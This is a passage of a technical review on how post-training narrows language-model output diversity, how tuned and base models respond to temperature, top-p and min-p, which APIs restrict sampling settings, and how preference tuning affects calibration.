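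The experiment shows that a base model can have a narrow range of continuations once the right words are in its context. It doesn't show that a tuned model follows the same continuations, because B measures how many options there are, not which ones. Nudging also inserts words wherever the base model is uncertain, not only at the opening, so it removes some of the widest choices. A cleaner test would give the base model a fixed opening, let it continue without further insertions, and compare its token probabilities with the tuned model's.

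There is also evidence that tuning adds something new. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), banning a single punctuation mark or common word made responses from seven tuned models 14% to 48% less comprehensive, while base models showed no systematic loss under the same bans. The researchers then used linear probes, which are simple regressions on a model's internal activations, to predict the length of a response before the model began writing. The probes explained 51% to 94% of the variance in tuned models, but in base models they did worse than guessing the average.

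Some of this evidence supports Yang and colleagues. In the most fragile model, suppressing only a conversational opener such as "Certainly!" caused a 40% loss, so the first few words can matter a great deal. But if tuning only selected among existing paths, a base model's activations should carry some of the same information about the coming response. Base models often run on with no natural end, which may account for some of the difference in the probes. Steering toward existing paths plausibly explains the drop in B at the first tokens, but probably not everything that tuning changes.

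### How the dispute over RLHF began

Many people first heard of this narrowing from Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which a researcher writing as janus attributed it to the wrong training method. Janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the tuned model gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time, often with more than 99% probability on individual tokens. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model strongly favored 97.

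The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF, but text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. According to comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used FeedME, which is SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers gave the top rating.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from the same company, Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across a handful of prompts, neither the base model nor the tuned models had consistently higher entropy, and the RLHF model's entropy was sometimes higher than the base model's. The post suggests that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to that of its starting point, whereas ordinary SFT has no such penalty. The penalty protects entropy only weakly at the small values of its weight, β,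 that developers use.

The evidence is also limited. The entropy comparison covers only the next token after each prompt, and OpenAI's interface did not return probabilities for every token. One commenter pointed out that a model can have many options at each token and still end every story at a wedding party. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's.

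The comments also raise the possibility that SFT copied the effects of RLHF. According to OpenAI's Jan Leike, the top-rated samples used for FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, and very few, if any, came from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their narrow output distributions by imitation.

The random-number test still produces lopsided results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the results of asking each model 200 times, at T = 1, for a random integer from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89% of cases. GPT-5.4 varied much more, producing 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, appeared 11% of the time. The paper attributes the skew to post-training as a whole, and tests of finished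 models cannot show which stage of it is responsible.

### Measurements after each stage

Measuring the effect of each training stage requires checkpoints from the end of each one, which few developers release. Yang and colleagues used two sizes of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and a set of models from the open-source RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its "Think" line, which reasons before answering, and its "Instruct" line, which answers directly. They measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of 16 responses to the same prompt. The Olmo 3 figures below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

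| Models | Measure | SFT | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | B on stories | −42.3% | −20.5% (DPO) | not measured |
| OLMo-2 13B | B on stories | −14.9% | −25.6% (DPO) | not measured |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | B on stories | 4.05 → 2.35 | 2.35 → 2.17 (DPO or PPO) | not measured |
| Olmo 3 Think | Semantic diversity | −62 points | −4 points (DPO) | +4 points |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Semantic diversity | −38 points | −23 points (DPO) | −5 points |

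Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF. In the RLHFlow models, PPO narrowed the distribution as much as DPO did, and both narrowed it far less than SFT did. When B is converted to entropy per token, SFT accounts for about 87% of the total reduction.

Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the updated model's own outputs, preserved more breadth than ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it trains on fresh outputs. But PPO also trains on fresh outputs and narrowed the distribution as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh outputs alone cannot be enough to preserve breadth.

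SFT caused the larger loss in most of these comparisons, but not in OLMo-2 13B. Two other studies also point to SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* tracked pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem. During SFT on reasoning tasks, pass@1 improved while pass@k fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to SFT data that is much less varied than pre-training text, and finds that it worsens with model size. In OLMo-2, the loss at the SFT stage was instead smaller in the larger model, though that comparison covers only two sizes and uses a different measure.

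### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model that chooses evenly between two synonyms has two effective options at that token, but its responses mean the same thing either way. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore separates the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

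On story prompts, Olmo 3's Think model used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. A score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the semantic diversity of the same outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training increased variety.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, used a different measure and concluded that RLHF does not add to the narrowing. This contradicts Kirk and colleagues' earlier finding that RLHF reduces diversity more than SFT does. Mahapatra's study covers 17 models, including four small ones trained for the study. Mahapatra generated 1,000 texts from each of the other 13 at T = 0.7, counted 24 features of style, such as headers, numbered lists, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each count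 by the feature's frequency in human text to get an amplification ratio.

The claim about RLHF depends on four pairs of base and tuned models:

| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

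Three of the four ratios more than doubled, yet the changes were not statistically significant, so the test is too noisy to rule out an effect. One feature can also dominate an average. The tuned OLMo-1B used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human texts did, which accounts for over four-fifths of its average ratio. Only the two Llama pairs involved RLHF, and comparing a base model with a finished one cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. The ratios also don't measure entropy, since a model could put a header on every essay and still vary the text below it.

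Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models also differ in their SFT data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT restored some of the lost diversity, so Instruct's outputs were more diverse when DPO began. Karouzos and colleagues give this as the main reason DPO reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think.

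The different starting points may not fully explain why DPO reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think. Even as a share of the diversity each model still had, DPO removed about 37% from Instruct and only about 11% from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model whose diversity has already collapsed distinguishes little between preferred and rejected responses, and so receives smaller updates. The two model lines also used different preference data, which could have a similar effect.

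When SFT data comes from other models, it is hard to tell which training stage caused the narrowing. DeepSeek-R1 had been through reinforcement learning before it generated examples for Olmo 3, and RLHF models may similarly have generated some of the FeedME samples. If reinforcement learning narrowed a teacher's outputs, training on them would narrow the student during SFT. A stage-by-stage measurement would correctly record a large drop in diversity at SFT, but replacing SFT with another method while keeping the same examples might bring little improvement. The best test would hold the training method fixed and vary only the source of the examples, comparing human writers, base models and tuned models.

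### Entropy under RLVR

Olmo 3's RLVR training omitted the KL penalty, which should make it easier for one correct answer to crowd out the others. Even so, the "RL-Zero" models, trained with RLVR directly from the base model, narrowed only mildly, keeping an average of 93% of the base model's semantic diversity. Tasks such as story writing, which the rewards did not target, raised this average because their diversity barely changed. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of their diversity, compared with 88% for those rewarded for passing code tests.

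RLVR, applied after SFT and DPO, had opposite effects on the two main lines. Think regained 4 points of diversity, whereas Instruct lost another 5. The loss was much larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty lets a model again produce answers that earlier training had suppressed. But Instruct was trained without the penalty too, so the starting point must also matter.

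Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct responses alone, to separate real narrowing from the removal of wrong answers. On mathematics tasks, 57% to 64% of the total drop in diversity remained, compared with less than 10% on the HumanEval programming test. These figures cover post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much RLVR contributed.

Comparisons with distilled reasoning models don't isolate the effect of RLVR either. Yang and colleagues found that Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a lower B than ordinary tuned Llama models at every response length they compared. That lower B could come from R1's reinforcement learning, from the SFT on its outputs, or from both.

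Too much SFT can also leave RLVR with little to work on. Because GRPO scores responses relative to their group, a group in which all are right, or all are wrong, gives the model no signal about which to favour. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* gives the variance of the advantages within a group of g responses, each correct with probability p, as

p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g

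For groups of eight, this is 0.22 when p is 50% and 0.04 when p is 5%. The paper puts the danger threshold for this group size at p = 8.3%, where half of all groups contain no correct response.

Two coding models went through between 1 and 5.8 passes of the SFT data, followed by GRPO. The more heavily trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B crossed the threshold, and the model's best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as SFT lengthened. Qwen checkpoints with higher entropy before GRPO tended to finish better, while those with higher pass@1 tended to finish worse. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B stayed at least four times above the threshold, and GRPO improved its pass@10 from every checkpoint. Two models are not enough to establish the threshold in general, but the Qwen results show that choosing the checkpoint with the best pass@1 can be a mistake before RLVR.

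## How tuned models respond to temperature and top-p, and who can still set them

Temperature and top-p matter only when the most likely token has serious alternatives, and tuned models usually have fewer of these than base models. As this suggests, tuned models generally react less to both settings over the range most people use, but they can still behave badly at very low and very high temperatures. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted or withdrew these settings for many of the best-known commercial models.

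### Why a peaked distribution resists small changes

Suppose a tuned model gives one token a probability of 98%. Ten sensible alternatives get 0.19% each, and the other 31,989 tokens in its 32,000-token vocabulary share the last 0.1%.

| | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 99.97% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 67.7% | 14.0% |
| Ten sensible alternatives together | 0.03% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
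| All other tokens together | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 21.8% | 79.9% |
| Number of tokens that top-p = 0.9 keeps | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 17,300 | about 28,000 |

At temperatures up to 1.2, a top-p of 0.9 removes every token except the most likely one, so sampling picks the same token as greedy decoding.

Above that, top-p soon starts adding junk tokens. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 makes each sensible alternative about 23 times as likely relative to the top token, but makes each of the almost 32,000 other tokens about 5,600 times as likely. At T = 1.5, the top token and the ten sensible alternatives add up to only 78%, so top-p has to include junk to reach 90%. In this example, only temperatures between about 1.27 and 1.38 let top-p add sensible alternatives without junk.

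Without top-p, output starts to degrade at a lower temperature than you would expect from the top token's probability. At T = 1.2, that token still has a 93% probability, but the chance of sampling no junk tokens across 200 such positions is only about 3%.

A flatter distribution, which is more typical of a base model, is sensitive even to small changes in temperature or top-p. Suppose the top token has a probability of 30%, ten alternatives have 6.9% each, and unlikely tokens share the remaining 1%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the top token to 54% and nearly eliminates the unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the top token and nine of the alternatives.

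These figures again assume that temperature is applied before the top-p cut. By default, llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers, applies top-p first and temperature last. In the peaked example, top-p would then remove every token except the 98% one, and no temperature setting could restore the others.

### Measured sensitivity

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Each prompt included five worked examples with written-out reasoning. They ran five models at two temperatures, with and without a top-p cut, and recorded the percentage of correct answers:

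| Model | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | T = 0.6, no cut | T = 1, p = 0.9 | T = 1, no cut | Relative loss, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (tuned) | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (tuned) | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
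| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a loss of typically less than 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. That is a little generous to the tuned models, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost nearly 20%, slightly more than the 70B base model. Size seems to matter about as much as tuning. Moving from 8B to 70B cut the relative loss by 13 percentage points for the base models and 17 for the Instruct models, while moving from base to Instruct cut it by 12 points at 8B and 15 at 70B.

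In all five models, raising the temperature and removing the top-p cut together lowered scores more than the two changes did separately. The base 70B model lost 4 points without top-p and 6 points at the higher temperature, but 14.5 points with both. This makes sense if the losses come from unlikely tokens. A low temperature and a top-p cut both suppress those tokens, so either one limits the losses somewhat when the other is missing.

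The branching factor, the effective number of next-token options, predicts these losses only roughly. On the same questions at T = 0.6, the base 8B model had the highest branching factor, 1.35, and lost the most. The tuned 8B model and the base 70B model both had a branching factor of 1.31 and lost similar amounts. But the DeepSeek distilled model had the lowest, 1.23, and still lost three times as much as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose branching factor was 1.28. Smaller models may be worse at recovering from a mistaken token, which the branching factor does not measure.

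The comparison also doesn't isolate preference fine-tuning. DeepSeek made the distilled model with SFT on R1's outputs and no preference training of its own, yet it was about half as sensitive as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also writes much longer reasoning before it answers. The test shows that finished assistants tend to be more robust than base models of the same size, but not which part of their training is responsible.

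Earlier studies had already found weak effects. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave multiple-choice problems to nine models, using five styles of prompt. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but higher temperatures did make the wording of the answers more varied. All nine models were tuned, so the study could not compare tuned models with base models.

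*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) compares decoding methods on tuned and untuned models. The best method depended on the task, and the choice of method mattered less for tuned models. Some methods got their best scores only when their settings were carefully adjusted to the task, so those scores are a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get.

A later study, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (2025), tested open models on six abilities at temperatures up to 2, and a few of the models up to 4. The effect differed by ability, and larger models reached higher temperatures before their performance changed sharply. That fits the size effect in Yang and colleagues' table. Their test stopped at T = 1, below the temperatures where the peaked example above breaks down, so it provides little evidence about how tuned models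 behave at high temperatures.

### Factual and creative prompts

Touvron and colleagues, who developed Llama 2, found that one model can be insensitive to temperature on some prompts and quite sensitive on others. They wrote ten creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and ten factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. They sampled 25 responses to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and repeated this for the SFT model and for successive rounds of RLHF. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the wording of each response overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more variety.

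After RLHF, raising the temperature still added variety on creative prompts, much as it had in the SFT model. On factual prompts, the effect shrank with each round of RLHF until the model gave much the same answer even at high temperatures. Touvron and colleagues described this as RLHF rescaling the temperature according to the context.

The formula for the RLHF optimum offers a simple explanation of why temperature affects some prompts more than others. Suppose a correct answer scores one point higher than a wrong one, and β is 0.01, as it was for the smaller Llama 2 models. If the two answers were equally likely in the reference model, the optimum puts their log-probabilities 100 apart. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the gap to 67, so the wrong answer still has no realistic chance of appearing. If two openings for a poem earn almost the same reward, the gap between them stays close to what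 it was in the reference model, and temperature affects it as before. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the contrast between the two kinds of prompt should remain.

This makes it hard to describe RLHF as lowering the temperature by a fixed amount, because the amount would have to differ between prompts. It also limits what an accuracy benchmark can show about decoding in general. MMLU questions have one right answer each, so they resemble the factual prompts, and a model's score on Yang and colleagues' test could stay almost the same while its stories changed a great deal.

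The evidence is thin because it covers only twenty prompts and one family of models. Self-BLEU also measures just wording, so the Llama 2 poems, like Olmo 3's stories, could have become more varied in wording but more alike in content.

### Reasoning models that loop

Greedy decoding causes problems for reasoning models, although it ought to be safe for an insensitive model, since sampling would mostly choose the same tokens. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding made R1 repeat itself more and made scores vary considerably between checkpoints, so it evaluated the model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. In the model card for Qwen3 (2025), Alibaba tells users not to decode greedily in thinking mode because it leads to poorer performance and endless repetition.

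GPT-2 got stuck in the same kind of repetition loop in Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, but a reasoning model generates thousands more tokens in which this can happen. Suppose that at the end of a repeated passage, the model has a 95% probability of repeating it again and a 5% probability of moving on. Greedy decoding never moves on. Sampling at T = 1 moves on after about 20 repetitions on average, and sampling at T = 0.6 after about 136. At either temperature, a top-p of 0.9 would remove the option of moving on. A small probability that contributes almost nothing to a model's entropy can therefore determine whether it ever finishes an answer. In practice, a model can leave a loop at more than one point, which is presumably why the usual settings work as well as they do.

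*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that open reasoning models often looped at low temperatures, and that larger models did so less. Distilled models looped a lot even when the models that produced their training data rarely did, which suggests that imperfect learning is an important cause. The researchers used an artificial task, finding a path through a graph, to show one way this can happen. When the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a circular step is easy, the model puts too much probability on the circular one. Raising the temperature helped the model escape loops but did not correct the underlying error, and the reasoning remained much longer than necessary.

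Google gave a similar warning in its 2025 developer guide for Gemini 3, a closed model. It strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or worse performance, especially on difficult mathematics and reasoning. This reverses the older practice of lowering the temperature for tasks that need an exact answer.

Developers' recommended settings for open-weight models differ more than one might expect. The figures below come from the developers' model cards and usage instructions, except those for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family. These are the defaults in *gemma 4 26b a4b*, the hosting company EmpirioLabs' documentation for one of the Gemma 4 models.

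| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | none given |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking mode | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | 1.0 | none given |
| Gemma 4 26B (host's default) | 1.0 | 0.95 | none given |

The gpt-oss settings leave the trained distribution unchanged, and the Gemma defaults trim only the tail. The settings DeepSeek and Alibaba recommend sharpen it, but none of the recommendations comes close to greedy decoding. A researcher who applies one "standard" temperature to all of these models will depart from the recommended settings for some of them.

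### Min-p and the dispute over its gains

Because top-p breaks down at high temperatures, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed a different cut in *Turning Up the Heat*. Min-p keeps every token that satisfies

p_i ≥ m · p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and m is a setting, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. When the model is confident, p_max is large and the cut is strict. When the model is uncertain, the cut loosens.

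In the peaked example, min-p with m = 0.1 keeps only the top token up to a temperature of about 2.7. From there to about 7.5, it also keeps all ten sensible alternatives and no junk, whereas top-p had a usable temperature range only about 0.1 wide. At T = 3, the top token has a probability of 45% under min-p and each alternative has 5.5%.

This happens because min-p depends only on the ratio between a token's probability and the top token's. Top-p depends on a running total, which thousands of junk tokens can swell even though each one is very unlikely. The example favors min-p because it leaves a huge gap between the least likely sensible token and the most likely junk token. In a real vocabulary, the probabilities of sensible and junk tokens overlap, so any threshold will exclude some sensible tokens or admit some junk.

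Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved quality and diversity, especially at higher temperatures. They tested Mistral and Llama 3 models on science questions, grade-school mathematics and creative writing, and reported that human raters preferred the min-p texts. ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that it did not support the claims. According to their analysis, the original human evaluation omitted some of the collected data and misused statistical tests. With the full data and corrected tests, they found that min-p did not beat the other methods on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human evaluation with a different task and scoring guide, but the critics concluded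 that it showed no advantage for min-p either.

The benchmark dispute is about how many settings researchers try for each method. Every score contains some luck, so the best of twenty attempts tends to beat the best of five even when the methods are equally good. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the same number of settings for each method, min-p's lead disappeared. They also found no basis for the original paper's figures on how many software projects had adopted min-p, and the min-p team withdrew those figures.

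The critique of min-p's measured gains is persuasive, but min-p does exclude junk tokens at temperatures where top-p lets them in. A user who gets good text from top-p at an ordinary temperature has little reason to use those temperatures. The case for min-p is strongest for someone who needs an unusually high temperature, and whether the extra variety is worth having then depends on the quality of the text.

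### Which providers still accept the settings

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its decoding settings. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, and customers use them through an API, an interface for requests from other software. The developer decides which settings the API accepts, and the three largest developers have become much stricter about this.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove temperature and top-p from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so customers cannot set either parameter on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. Terra's default effort is medium, so a customer who wants a different temperature has to turn off reasoning first, which probably changes the output far more than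 the temperature will. The same restriction applies to token log-probabilities, which outside researchers need to compute entropy directly.

Anthropic removed the settings in steps. Its API had never offered high temperatures. The reference documentation gives a range of 0.0 to 1.0, with a default of 1.0, so customers could only sharpen the distribution, and even 0.0 did not make the output fully deterministic. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, a request that set both temperature and top-p returned an error. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, rejects any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's API changelog, *Claude Platform* (2026), records the same restriction for Opus 4.8 in May.

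Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the later steps. In August the company removed the three parameters from its Python library. In October it warned that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5 if it set them. Then, on October 21, it released a new version of the API. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), that version rejects any request containing one of the three parameters, even at its default value. Requests without them run at a temperature of 1.0.

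Customers can still set custom temperature and top-p values on older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, by sending requests under the previous API version, 2023-06-01. Opus 4.7 and its successors use only the default settings under either version. Customers who change the settings on Sonnet 4.6 may lose the watermark that Anthropic embeds in generated text.

Google's API accepts temperature and top-p but ignores them on its newer models. *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* says this applies to both models and all later releases, and that future generations will return an error instead. The *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* confirms that this model ignores them too. Earlier, in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one user complained that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unsuitable for long chats without lower settings. Another replied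 that Google no longer wanted people to change them, although the API still allowed it.

| Model or interface | What happens to a custom temperature or top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, API version 2023-06-01 | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Error |
| Any Claude model, API version 2026-10-21 | Error, even for the default value |
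| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | Ignored |
| Gemma 4 26B through EmpirioLabs | Accepted, with temperatures from 0 to 2 |

None of the three companies explains the withdrawal in these documents. The closest thing to a reason is Google's earlier warning about looping, but there Google only advised against low temperatures on Gemini 3. That does not explain the removal of top-p or of temperatures above 1.

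The companies suggest other controls. For more consistent output, Google recommends explicit rules in the system instruction, the standing text that accompanies every request. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it suggests the thinking level and schemas that fix the answer's format. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an effort setting that governs the depth of thinking, the delay and the cost. These controls can make answers more alike or more carefully reasoned, but none rescales the token probabilities. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's migration guide gives no substitute for customers who drop a custom temperature on Sonnet 4.6.

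An ignored setting is more dangerous for research than a rejected one. A script that runs Gemini 3.6 Flash at five temperatures will finish without an error and return five samples from the same distribution, so the researcher could easily conclude that the model is insensitive to temperature. An intermediary can cause the same problem. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it silently ignores all three parameters for Claude Sonnet 5. Researchers can check for this by setting an extreme value on a prompt whose output should vary with it, such as a request for a story, and seeing whether anything changes.

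With open weights, a user can go beyond the range of settings that a host like EmpirioLabs allows. Running the model directly gives access to every logit at every position, so the user can set any temperature, choose whether temperature or top-p is applied first, or write a new truncation rule. Mixing in a reference model's logits also requires this access. Direct comparisons between base and tuned models at matched settings therefore depend on open-weight models, and the results may not carry over to the larger closed models that most people use.

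## Calibration after preference fine-tuning

If a model is well calibrated, an answer it gives 80% probability has about an 80% chance of being right. Base models are fairly well calibrated, at least for short answers. Preference fine-tuning usually makes the probabilities too high. It can also make repeated samples agree when all of them are wrong, so users lose disagreement between samples as a sign of error.

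### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

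In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained, and the model solved nine of them.

| Stated confidence | Problems | Solved | Average confidence | Share solved | Contribution to ECE |
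|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| All | 87 | 9 | 0.617 | 0.103 | 0.513 |

The model's confidence figures were still useful despite a very poor ECE of 0.513. It solved three of the eight problems it rated in the 80s and only two of the 42 it rated in the 50s. AUROC measures this ability to rank as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.714 here, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conversely, a model that gives 50% to everything and is right half the time has an ECE of zero but no ability to rank. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), penalizes both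 poor calibration and poor ranking.

ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins and which answers they count, so figures from different studies are seldom comparable.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Pre-training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, it could therefore reduce its loss by lowering that probability to 60%.

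Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on that confidence would lower the model's loss. They conjecture that pre-training finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. For written answers, the adjustments are easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it produces the first token.

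Reward training has no such correction, even if the reward model's scores for two possible answers equal their chances of being right, 0.6 and 0.4. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the first answer's probability from 60% in the reference model to 92%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 responses at T = 1, grouped those that gave the same answer, even if worded differently, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Tuned models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT versions were better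 calibrated than the DPO version. This fits the theory, since SFT uses the same loss as pre-training.

Written-out reasoning also disrupted calibration, even in base models. On mathematics problems the most common answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a weak plurality, so the base models were underconfident. A model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Poor calibration in a reasoning model therefore doesn't alone show that reward training caused it.

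### One temperature for four letters

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. An RLHF model trained from the same base models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The paper presented this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

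OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two plots. Each groups the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU into bins and shows how often the options in each bin were correct. The pre-trained model's points lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's points clearly depart from it. RLHF had little effect on GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

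Using a temperature in this way is called temperature scaling. Researchers fit T to questions with known answers, usually by minimizing the average of −ln p for the correct option, and then use it to rescale the model's probabilities rather than to generate text. At T = 2.5, a model that gives one letter 97% and the other three 1% each has a corrected confidence of 68%. The letters keep the same ranking, so accuracy doesn't change. A single T works if tuning has stretched the gaps between the letters' log-probabilities by about the same factor on most questions.

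Long text breaks several of these conditions:

- A tester can ignore every token except the four letters, but a generator has to sample from the whole vocabulary. In the peaked example from the previous section, unlikely tokens would hold about 95% of the probability at T = 2.5.
- The confidence in an answer is the total probability of every way of wording it. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer, and a temperature applied token by token doesn't scale that total in any simple way.
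- Tuning changes some tokens and prompts much more than others, as Touvron and colleagues saw with factual and creative requests, so a T that suits one position may be wrong for the next.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) address the last of these in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* by predicting a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal features. They report 10% to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks, with no loss of the gains from RLHF. The method still needs access to the model's internals and doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings.

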